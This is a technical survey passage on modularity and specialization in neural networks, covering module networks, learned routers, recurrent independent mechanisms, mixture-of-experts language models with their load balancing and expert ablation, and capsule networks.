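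Each image in the test contains five scattered letters or digits, and the questions have the form "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, each symbol on the left of the question is paired with only one symbol on the right during training. The networks therefore train on 144 questions, with a million images, and are tested on the other 4,896.

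Bahdanau and colleagues connected three modules in two ways. In the tree layout, one module receives the first symbol's name, another receives the second's, and both pass their results to a third, which receives the relation. In the chain layout, each module passes its result to the next. The tree was almost perfect on the hardest version. The chain barely beat guessing there, and it still failed when each symbol had 18 partners in training. On the hardest version, the chain also did worse than two general-purpose networks without this modular design, MAC and FiLM, which had error rates of 14% and 35%.

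They then made the choice of layout part of training, starting from different probabilities of using the tree. The table shows averages over five runs on the hardest version. One type of module uses mostly the same weights for every word, while in the other every weight depends on the word.

| Weights | Tree probability at start | Tree probability after training | Errors on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
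| Mostly shared | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5 |
| Mostly shared | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| Mostly shared | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| Word-specific | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9 |
| Word-specific | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Word-specific | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2 |

Networks that started with a strong preference kept it, whether it was right or wrong. A chain can learn the questions it trains on, so the training loss does little to push the network toward another layout. Even a 10% chance of starting with the right layout is optimistic, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the number of modules.

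It was also hard to learn which word each module should read. With one partner per symbol, the average error was 27%, even though the researchers had fixed the tree layout. Each left symbol determined the right one, so a module could read the wrong word without making mistakes in training. With two partners per symbol, the right assignment became the easiest to learn, and nine out of ten runs were almost perfect.

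The tree's success is therefore partly due to the people who chose it. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) notes the same limitation in its own comparison, in which module networks generalized better than monolithic ones but received an optimal layout for every question.

### Why early winners take all the inputs

Other designs let the router choose modules one step at a time. In *Routing Networks* (Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, 2017), the router takes the current activations, the task and the depth as input and picks one of several blocks, each a layer or a small network. The block transforms the activations, and the router chooses again. Ten blocks and three steps give 1,000 possible paths.

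Picking a block is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful derivative, so Rosenbaum and colleagues train the router by reinforcement learning. The router receives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while backpropagation updates only the blocks on the chosen path. On 20 related image tasks, this approach matched the accuracy of an established method for sharing layers and took 85% less training time.

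The difficulty is that the router has to compare blocks that are themselves still learning. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, describe a version of this training whose objective, for one input and one module per input, is

B = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability that the router picks module i, and rᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that module i gives to the correct answer. On average, the gradient for the weights of module i is pᵢ times the gradient of rᵢ. A module that the router picks 90% of the time therefore gets nine times the weight in training of one that it picks 10% of the time. If the router computes its probabilities from scores zᵢ with the usual softmax function, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), then

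∂B/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − B).

A module's score rises when the module does better than the average B, but this increase is also multiplied by pᵢ. A module that starts slightly ahead receives more inputs, improves faster and then receives even more. A module that receives few inputs improves slowly, and even if it became the best one for some inputs, its score would hardly rise.

*Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between using the most suitable modules and trying neglected ones. One remedy is to pick modules partly at random at first and switch to the learned router later. Another is to route by task or text genre instead of by individual example, which makes the choice more robust. A third, common in language models built from experts, is to penalize unequal use of the modules.

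Kirsch and colleagues avoid collapse without such a penalty. If a stands for a complete choice of modules, their objective for each example is

log Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x),

the log probability of the correct answer y, taking all possible choices into account. Choosing three of 15 modules in each of two layers already gives 15⁶, or about 11 million, possibilities, so training cannot add them all up. Instead it works as follows:

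1. Assign a random choice of modules to every training example.
2. For a batch of examples, draw a few alternatives from the router. Replace an example's current choice if an alternative gives a higher value of p(y | x, a) p(a | x).
3. Keep the choices fixed for many gradient steps. These steps train the modules on the examples assigned to them and train the router to predict the assignments.
4. Return to step 2.

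The many gradient steps in step 3 are essential because they give every module time to learn from its initial examples before the next comparison. Kirsch and colleagues also found that collapsed networks fit the data worse than networks that used all their modules, so collapse is a failure of training rather than a sign that one module was enough for the task.

They tested the method on newspaper text, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Choosing one of 15 modules at each word gave a perplexity of 230. A single fixed module gave 247, and three fixed modules, which need three times the computation, gave 241. Reinforcement learning with 15 modules also gave 241, and a method that adds noise to the router's scores gave 423. Some modules specialized in recognizable contexts, such as numerals, the beginnings of sentences and the word "the". On small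 photographs, however, routing improved accuracy on the training images but not on new ones, because the router relied on accidental details.

### Modules that compete for input

In recurrent independent mechanisms (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), each module is a small recurrent network with its own state, and the modules compete for the input at every time step without a central router. Goyal and colleagues argue that such separation is hard for an ordinary recurrent network to learn, because keeping six independent processes apart would require setting five sixths of its recurrent connections to exactly zero.

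One time step has four stages:

1. Each module computes a query from its state, a vector that encodes what kind of input is relevant to it. Each element of the input gets a key, which the query can match, and a value, which holds its content. An empty element made of zeros joins the input.
2. The attention weights of a module with query q are softmax(qKᵀ/√d), where the rows of K are the keys and d is their length. The weights add up to 1, so attention to the empty element is attention withheld from the real input. A fixed number of modules with the least weight on the empty element become active. If two of three modules may be active and their weights on the empty element are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the first and the third win.
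3. Each active module updates its state from what it has read, using weights of its own. The others keep their states unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all modules, including the inactive ones, through a second round of attention, and add the result to their own states.

The modules thus communicate sparingly, and an inactive module can hold information until another module uses it. In one test, a network had to reproduce a short sequence after a run of blank inputs. After training with 50 blanks, networks with this design made no errors with 200, but LSTMs and a transformer made errors. The set of active modules changed during the blank period. In another test, networks with this design trained on videos of four bouncing balls and then predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did.

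It is less clear that competition is the cause. Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to read handwritten digits pixel by pixel at a resolution of 14 × 14, and tested them at 19 × 19. Accuracy was 73.4% with four of the six modules active, 43.1% with five and 56.2% with all six. An LSTM with the same total state size scored 52.2%. The irregular pattern across module counts may partly reflect the small number of runs (three). On Atari games, removing the competition for input lowered scores substantially, but the network still beat the LSTM.

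Better generalization also does not prove that each module can work independently of the others. According to *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), recurrent independent mechanisms tend to become coupled, and they worked consistently only alongside the modules they were trained with.

### Equal use without separate functions

To find out whether modules take on separate jobs, one needs to know what the jobs are. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore generated data from known rules. In the simplest case, the network receives two numbers and a label c, and has to compute

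y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each value of c has its own pair of coefficients. Mittal and colleagues gave each network as many modules as there were rules and measured how often each module was active for each rule.

Two of their measures separate collapse from lack of specialization. With R equally common rules, collapse is 1 − R · min p(m), where p(m) is module m's share of the total activity. It is 0 if all modules are equally active and 1 if some module is never active. The other measure is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rule and module, meaning how much knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. It is 0 if every rule has its own module and 1 if the rule makes no difference. For four rules and four modules, the two measures give:

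| How the router distributes the rules | Collapse | Lack of specialization |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module handles two rules, another is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles everything | 1 | 1 |

The third row has perfectly balanced use and no division of labour. A penalty on unequal use would have nothing to correct there.

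Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on between 2 and 32 rules. They compared a monolithic network, a modular one with a learned router, a modular one whose router received only the label c, and one with perfect routing, in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module. Perfect routing gave the best results in most cases and the fastest training, and its advantage was largest with many rules. Learned routing usually beat the monolithic network, but often only slightly, and with few rules the monolithic network did about as well or better. Networks with learned routers showed collapse and weak specialization, which both worsened as the number of rules increased.

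Hiding the two numbers from the router helped only a little, although the label alone is enough for perfect routing. One likely reason is that every module still received the label. A module can then switch between several rules internally, and the loss doesn't reward giving each rule its own module.

In these experiments, Mittal and colleagues used no balancing penalties and did not tune the training settings for each network, so a well-tuned router might come closer to perfect routing. They also used unlimited training data, and the benefit of specialization could be larger or smaller with limited data.

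### Information that crosses between modules

Two separate groups of units may not specialize even without a router, as Béna and Goodman found with a network in which each group reads one digit. The network has to return one of the two digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other if one is even and one is odd, so each group only needs to pass on one bit, whether its own digit is even.

The first version of their study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used groups of 100 units, with up to 10,000 connections in each direction. To measure specialization, they froze the trained network and retrained only the output weights of one group, once to identify its own digit and once to identify the other group's digit. These weights received the activations of five units, too few to carry much of the original image. Specialization is (A − B)/(A + B), where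 A is the accuracy on the group's own digit and B is the accuracy on the other digit. If A were 90% and B were 10%, the chance level, specialization would be 0.8.

On this measure, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained. A measure based on correlations gave the same threshold. A third, based on weight masks, rose earlier but stayed low until about 11% remained. The task requires the groups to send only one bit, but the loss doesn't discourage them from sending more, and even 100 connections can carry the whole digit.

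In the later version, Béna and Goodman found that specialization also depends on the data and on the size of the groups. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because one digit then reveals the other. When both groups saw both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize both. This is compatible with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that small networks share more of their weights, though sharing may seem the opposite of specialization. In both cases, limited size discourages duplication, either of one function in two places or of both functions in both groups.

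Jarvis and colleagues studied the same kind of leakage mathematically. Their simplest case has eight objects described by three features, size, shape and colour, each with two possible values. The network also receives a label that identifies each object. Some outputs depend on one feature, others on the object's identity. Three suitable examples are enough to learn the outputs that depend on features, and four random examples are enough 91% of the time. Learning the outputs that depend on identity requires all eight.

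Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if it computes the feature outputs from the features alone and keeps the features out of the identity outputs. They prove that a densely connected linear network trained by gradient descent from small weights never becomes systematic on such data. Features and identity labels are correlated, so training strengthens them together. If both inputs have the same strength, then in the solution for eight objects, 8/9 of each feature output comes from the feature itself and 1/9 from the identity label.

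Separate modules solve the problem only if one module handles the features and nothing else, at both input and output. If any identity information reaches it, the network is no longer systematic. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognize red. If many of the red objects in its training images carry a Ferrari logo, the module may learn to respond partly to the logo.

However, this definition requires complete separation. A network that takes 8/9 of its answer from the right source does not meet it, but may still give nearly correct answers for new objects. The nonlinear networks of Redhardt and colleagues generalized to new combinations without built-in modules. The theorem therefore shows that modules are necessary for complete separation in this linear setting, which is a stronger property than good generalization.

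Jarvis and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks on images of three handwritten digits in a row. The network had to name each digit and also, through 1,000 separate outputs, the whole number. When one set of layers served both tasks, the whole-number task interfered with naming the digits. With two sets of layers, each half as large, errors on the individual digits in new images fell close to zero. But the researchers knew the two tasks and divided the network themselves.

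### Groups of units that compete for images

A method from 2026 looks for a useful division without knowing the tasks. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, split a layer of 512 units into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active, and the method sets the other groups to zero. The strength Eₖ is the length of group k's activation vector, and a softmax turns the four strengths into a distribution q. The loss is

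L = L_task + α[mean of H(q) − H(mean of q)],

where H is the entropy, which is low for a distribution concentrated on one group and high for an even one. The means are over a batch of images. The first entropy term favours a clear winner for each image, and the second favours equal use of the groups across images. Kirsch and colleagues had used the same two quantities to monitor their networks, whereas here they are part of the training objective. The routing terms do not use the class labels, which enter only through L_task.

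Rossigneux and Haroun trained a small image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 57.8% with competition and 58.8% for the ordinary network. Competition also made the choice of group depend more on the class, raising the mutual information between them from 0.04 to 0.65, where the maximum for four groups is about 1.39. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 groups, accuracy fell to 56.8%, compared with 51.0% for a separately learned router with balancing penalties. Two larger networks with four groups stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy of their ordinary versions.

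The groups must also be separate during training. In one comparison, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the routing terms in the loss but left all the groups active during training, and zeroed the losing groups only afterwards. The groups still responded to recognizable classes but did not work well alone, because they had learned to rely on each other.

Mutual information describes which images go to a group, but not what depends on that group. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore assigned each class to the group it used most, removed one group at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that group's classes with the loss on all others. They did the same for the ordinary network, but assigned each class to the group that responded to it most strongly. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

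| Routed layers | Network | Own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of three | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second of three | With competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third of three | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third of three | With competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the third layer, competition made the damage clearly more selective. In the second, the difference between the loss on a group's own classes and the loss on other classes was almost the same as in a network never trained with groups, although the ratio was about 2, compared with 1.5 in the ordinary network. So an 18-fold increase in mutual information came with only a modest change in what depends on each group.

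Even the result for the third layer does not establish whether the groups compute different things. If two groups had learned the same function for different classes, removing either one would still harm mostly its own classes. Sending one group's images through another group would help to test this, because groups with the same function should be interchangeable.

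## Mixture-of-experts language models

Large language models also use learned routers, though mainly to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this the dominant design for scaling up language models. Despite the name, standard training seldom produces experts that specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry, though some newer training methods come closer.

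### One token through an expert layer

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feedforward network with N experts, which are themselves feedforward networks. The router is a matrix with one row rᵢ for each expert. For a token with activation vector x, the layer works as follows:

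1. Compute a score for each expert, sᵢ = rᵢ · x.
2. Select the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Turn the selected scores into weights gᵢ that add up to 1, using a softmax.
4. Run only the selected experts and add up their weighted outputs, y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and x = (2, 1). If the router's rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 1), the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The router selects the first two experts, and a softmax over their scores gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If they return (1, 3) and (5, −1), the output is y = (2.08, 1.92), which the model adds to x before the next layer. The third and fourth experts compute nothing for this token, but the next token may go to them. Some models apply the softmax to all four scores before selecting, which would give the first two experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24.

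The number of experts determines how much a model can store, while k determines the computation per token. Mistral AI's Mixtral has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two of them for each token, so each token uses only 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that it beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compares a 16-billion-parameter mixture with a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The mixture did about as well overall with 40% of the computation, but it was weaker on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU (45.0% against 48.2%).

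Mixture-of-experts models save computation, but they do not save memory in the same way, because any expert might be needed for the next token. If a group of experts could handle one subject without the others, loading only that group would save memory too.

### Why balancing works against subject experts

Left alone, routers tend towards module collapse. Uneven use also slows the hardware, since experts often sit on different chips and the busiest one holds up the rest. Engineers therefore add a load-balancing loss,

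L_balance = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. For four equally used experts, the loss is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If every token goes to one expert, with an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8.

The loss depends heavily on which tokens enter these averages. Suppose that each of four experts handles one subject (code, mathematics, law or fiction), and the router always gives the matching expert a probability of 1. Over a batch with equal amounts of all four subjects, the loss is 1, its value for even use. But if engineers compute it separately on four small batches, one for each subject, all the tokens in each batch go to a single expert, and the loss is 4 each time. Training then pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts.

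Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open-source training software computes the loss in this second way, on batches of only a few texts. Qiu and colleagues instead shared the counts fᵢ between chips to average over a much larger batch. In a 15-billion-parameter model, going from 16 texts to 512 lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 48% to 54%. Experts also began to favour particular subjects. To check whether the larger number of tokens was responsible, they balanced a smaller model on a few tokens drawn at random from the large batch. This worked almost as well as using all of them (perplexity was 8.04 in both cases, against 8.17 for ordinary small batches), so the variety of the texts matters more than the number of tokens.

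Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest a mechanism in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They prove, in a simplified model, that if all the activation vectors in a batch share a component μ, balancing pushes the router to give every expert the same score for μ. Adding the same number to every score does not change which experts are chosen, so whatever the tokens have in common does not affect the routing. In a batch of only code, that would include the fact that it is code. The router of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, does suppress the shared component in its deeper layers. They found no such suppression in Trinity Mini, which was trained without a balancing loss but also with a different optimizer.

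Some methods balance experts without this pressure. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes one that adds a bias to each expert's score before selection. The bias rises when the expert gets too few tokens and falls when it gets too many, without adding anything to the loss. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 uses such biases and Qwen3 balances over the large batch. The biases still depend on varied text, since they also did much worse in experiments by Qiu and colleagues when adjusted on small batches. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that perfect balance and strong specialization can coexist, but not that training will find such a solution.

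### From word types to fine-grained tasks

The first analyses of large open models found little specialization by subject. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral routed scientific papers from arXiv, medical abstracts and philosophy papers to its experts in very similar proportions. Routing followed syntax more closely. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

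*OpenMoE* (2024) reports an even simpler pattern in models trained from scratch, which routed tokens mostly by their identity, regardless of context. One expert favoured "have", "has" and "had", and another favoured "can", "will" and "would". A third mainly received equals signs, line breaks and the word "and", which are common in code and mathematics, so it only appeared to specialize in those subjects. These preferences formed very early in training and then hardly changed. Different natural languages went to different experts to some extent, perhaps because they use different tokens. Japanese and Korean shared a preferred expert.

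These results may reflect how the models were trained more than their design. OpenMoE's training balanced the use of experts within small batches. Mixtral's experts probably started as copies of one dense network, which would make them similar. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute OpenMoE's fixed routing to insufficient training. In gpt-oss-20b, they found that the first layer routed the word "apple" to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but later layers routed it to increasingly different ones.

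More recent work describes experts in terms of narrower tasks. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label hundreds of experts based on the texts that activated them most, then tested the labels on new texts. They conclude that experts typically perform specific operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

One expert may have many such tasks. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. They argue that if an expert had a single subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller open model, compared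 with about 16.6 expected from random assignment.

Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence that experts, like units in superposition, handle collections of unrelated features to limit interference. Small-batch balancing also encourages this, because it spreads each subject across experts. But a single cluster is a strict standard for a subject expert, since a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The result therefore rules out narrow experts more clearly than broad ones.

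### Removing experts

Routing patterns show which experts process a text, but not whether the model needs them. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether experts were needed by ablating them in Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. Each token uses eight of 128 experts plus one that is always active. Before any ablation, they fixed a group of 16 experts for each of three languages and three kinds of ability, choosing those the router favoured most strongly relative to other text. They then blocked one group at a time, so the router sent its tokens to the next-best experts.

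The table shows how much the loss per token rose, in natural-log units. The third column gives the upper end of the range for removing 16 random experts. The last column gives the largest effect on any other language or, for abilities, on any other ability.

| Experts removed | Own text | Random experts | Largest effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
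| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

A group of experts counted as a module if removing it damaged performance on its own kind of text more than removing random experts did, and did at most a third as much damage on other text. Only Arabic passed once Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty. An increase of 1.80 in loss multiplies perplexity by about six. Spanish passed on one collection of texts but was borderline on another. The mathematics group looked selective in the table, but removing it lowered scores by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on a general exam. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the comparison is rough.

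The criterion is stricter than a double dissociation. Removing the Arabic experts raised the loss by 1.80 on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on Spanish, while removing the Spanish experts raised it by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. Mathematics and code also dissociate by this measure, though more weakly. The experts in Command A+ are therefore partly specialized, but deleting the Spanish group would noticeably damage performance on Arabic. This may not hold for other models. In Qwen3-30B, the experts favoured for different languages overlapped much more with each other than with those favoured for other tasks, whereas in Command A+ the difference was small.

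Ablation can also target single facts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts behind a fact by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. In GLM-4.5-Air, switching off the experts found for a question left the model unable to answer it in any language in only 69 of 381 cases (18%). Switching off experts found for a different question was only slightly more harmful than switching off random ones, so the effect was fairly specific. But the same experts may well store other facts that the test did not cover.

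### Smaller experts and shared experts

Dai and colleagues attribute weak specialization to two problems. With only 8 or 16 experts, each has to cover many kinds of knowledge. Each also has to learn its own copy of the knowledge they all need, such as basic grammar.

DeepSeekMoE splits every expert into several smaller ones and selects proportionally more of them, which leaves the computation unchanged. Splitting each of 16 experts into four, and choosing eight instead of two, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. DeepSeekMoE also keeps one or more experts permanently active, so that common knowledge can collect there. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the two changes together lowered the loss from 1.867 to 1.808, as much as making the experts of the older design 50% larger.

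When Dai and colleagues switched off the permanently active expert and used an extra routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the model had come to depend on the permanently active one. Blocking the highest-scoring routed experts also did more damage than in the older design, which is good evidence that the experts duplicated each other less. It doesn't show that they divide knowledge in a way an engineer could use. Command A+ also has small experts and a permanently active one, and most of its groups still failed the selectivity test.

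### Experts trained apart

Another way to obtain subject experts is to train each one on a different subject. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) made copies of a language model, trained each copy separately on one kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing, and combined their predictions. The combined copies predicted text better than one ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute. Splitting the data at random did not work well, so the benefit depended on specialization.

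*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) turns such copies into the experts of a single model and then trains them together. Joint training can undo the experts' specialization. Without load balancing, the router stopped using the code expert.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, avoids joint training. It starts from a model trained on public text. Each owner of a private data set adds a second expert to each layer, initially a copy of the public one, and trains only this expert and its row of the router. Because all the new experts learn to work alongside the same frozen public expert, they can later work alongside each other. The final router stacks their rows, with a small negative bias on each new expert because the router was never trained to choose between the new experts.

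The table compares models built from public text, mathematics, code and educational text. The average covers 24 tasks. "Joint" means an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data at once.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Trained further on code | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
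| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo kept the mathematics model's skill but lost some of the code model's. The shared anchor was crucial, since the average score fell to 38.8 when the experts were not trained to work with the public expert. The joint model with twice the computation, which is the fairer comparison for the amount of data, scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo.

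In return, an engineer can remove a data set's influence completely. Only the news expert learned from the private news articles, so deleting it removes everything the model learned from them. In a version with eight experts, this lowered the quality of generated news stories and left performance on unrelated tasks largely unchanged. The news expert still contains more than knowledge of news. It began as a copy of the public expert, so much of its general language ability probably duplicates what other experts have.

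### One pool of experts per document

FlexOlmo needs people to sort the data by subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses only the boundaries between documents, on the assumption that a document usually stays on one subject. During pretraining, the method averages the router's probabilities over all tokens in a document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. The router must then choose each token's experts from this pool. The pool size d varies randomly between documents, because a model trained with a single pool size worked poorly at other sizes. The method balances expert use across many documents at once, so the model can use all its experts evenly overall and still use only a few for each document.

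They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, 128 experts and eight active experts per token on a trillion tokens, along with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size. To test whether some experts could work without the others, they used a few example questions on a subject to find the most relevant experts and deleted the rest. The table shows the approximate loss of accuracy on subject exams, in percentage points.

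| Experts kept | EMO | Ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 128 | 1 | 10 |
| 16 of 128 | 3 | 15 |

The ordinary mixture scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, and guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points would remove most of its advantage over guessing. A more elaborate way of choosing the experts did not solve this problem. With all experts in place, EMO scored 0.4 points higher than the ordinary mixture on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests, a small loss in exchange for the separation.

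EMO also changed the routing. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the ordinary mixture produced groups such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO produced groups such as health and US politics. They also retrained a set of 32 experts separately and put them back into the full model. The full model improved but still performed worse than the 32 experts on their own, so the experts still affected one another.

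Keeping a group of experts and deleting the rest shows that the group is sufficient for a subject. Ablation instead tests whether the model loses the subject when that group is removed and everything else is kept. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off experts for gambling or dangerous biology, but they did not test this. If the remaining experts also contain some knowledge of biology, the model could keep part of the ability.

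### The dense network inside each expert

Experts are clearly modules in their wiring. Units in different experts of the same layer have no connections to each other, although all experts read from and write to the same activation vector. The experts of an ordinary mixture are functional modules only to a limited degree. Some are selective for a language or a fact, but few groups of experts can be removed cleanly or work alone. FlexOlmo and EMO each achieve one of these two properties because they are trained to.

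Even if the experts were perfectly separated, each would still be a smaller, densely connected network with the same problem. One expert in Mixtral has three weight matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, or about 176 million weights in total, and the design does not divide them further.

Sparse routing may make the units inside an expert somewhat easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from the activation of a single unit. This worked better in experts than in dense models, and better still when a model used a smaller fraction of its experts at a time. However, their method favoured the mixture-of-experts models, because they tested only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert and picked the best expert for each concept from many candidates.

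Units also separate by subject more clearly than whole experts do. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each unit by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight for its expert. They selected the top 6.25% of units for subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code in six models. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these units, while different subjects shared 15 to 24%.

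For a given subject, 13 to 23% of experts contained 66 to 83% of the units selected only for that subject, but the same experts also held units for other subjects. Deleting a whole expert to remove its medical units would therefore also delete some units for mathematics or code, while the medical units in other experts would remain.

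## Hierarchies built into the architecture

The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer are all on the same level, but modules can also be arranged in a hierarchy, so that parts combine into wholes or a slow component guides a fast one. Three well-known hierarchical designs are capsule networks for images, options in reinforcement learning, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model for puzzles. To establish that the levels matter, researchers have to remove them, keep the network's size and computation the same, and check whether performance falls, because a high score alone doesn't show this.

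### Parts that vote for wholes

A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector, whereas an ordinary unit outputs one number. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain part or object is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and tilt. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) connected a layer of capsules for parts to a layer of capsules for whole objects. They intended the network to build a parse tree for each image, in which every part belongs to one whole, as a nose belongs to a face.

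Each part i casts a vote for each whole j by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a learned matrix, ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ. A nose at a certain position and angle, for example, predicts where the face should be. If the mouth predicts the same face, there probably is one. Routing-by-agreement turns this into a procedure, in which a score bᵢⱼ for each pair starts at zero:

1. Apply a softmax to each part's scores to get shares cᵢⱼ, which divide the part's output among the wholes.
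2. Add up the weighted votes for each whole, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ.
3. Shrink the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction, vⱼ = (|sⱼ|²/(1 + |sⱼ|²)) · sⱼ/|sⱼ|.
4. Add the agreement ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ to the score bᵢⱼ, and return to step 1.

Suppose a nose and a mouth both vote (2, 0) for "face", while their votes for "house" are (0, 2) and (0, −2). At first each part gives half its output to each whole. The weighted votes for the face add up to (2, 0), which the network shrinks to (0.8, 0), and the votes for the house cancel out. Each part's agreement with the face is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so in the second round each part gives the face 83% of its output, and the length of the face vector rises to 0.92. Gradient descent learns the matrices, but the network computes the shares afresh for every image.

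In the hardest early test, each image contained two largely overlapping handwritten digits. The capsule network had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a larger convolutional network. With only one round of routing, in which every part divides its output equally, the error rate was 7.5%. Agreement between parts therefore accounted for most of the gain on this task.

The method did not scale to large images. *DeepCaps* (2019) points out that the original routing connects every capsule to every capsule in the next layer, which makes a deep stack as unwieldy as a stack of fully connected layers. It proposes routing whole blocks of capsules at once, which needs far fewer weights. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) attributes the lack of capsule networks for large data sets such as ImageNet to the computation that repeated routing requires.

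Reducing the computation needed for routing may not be enough to make capsule networks scale. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) found that the trained networks do not contain the parse trees that motivated the design. They also found that gradients vanish on the way to many capsules, which then learn almost nothing, and they consider it unlikely that the original architecture can go beyond toy examples. Capsule networks did improve results on overlapping digits, but this is not evidence that they had learned how parts form wholes. Slot-based models have no such tree and describe a scene as a flat set of objects.

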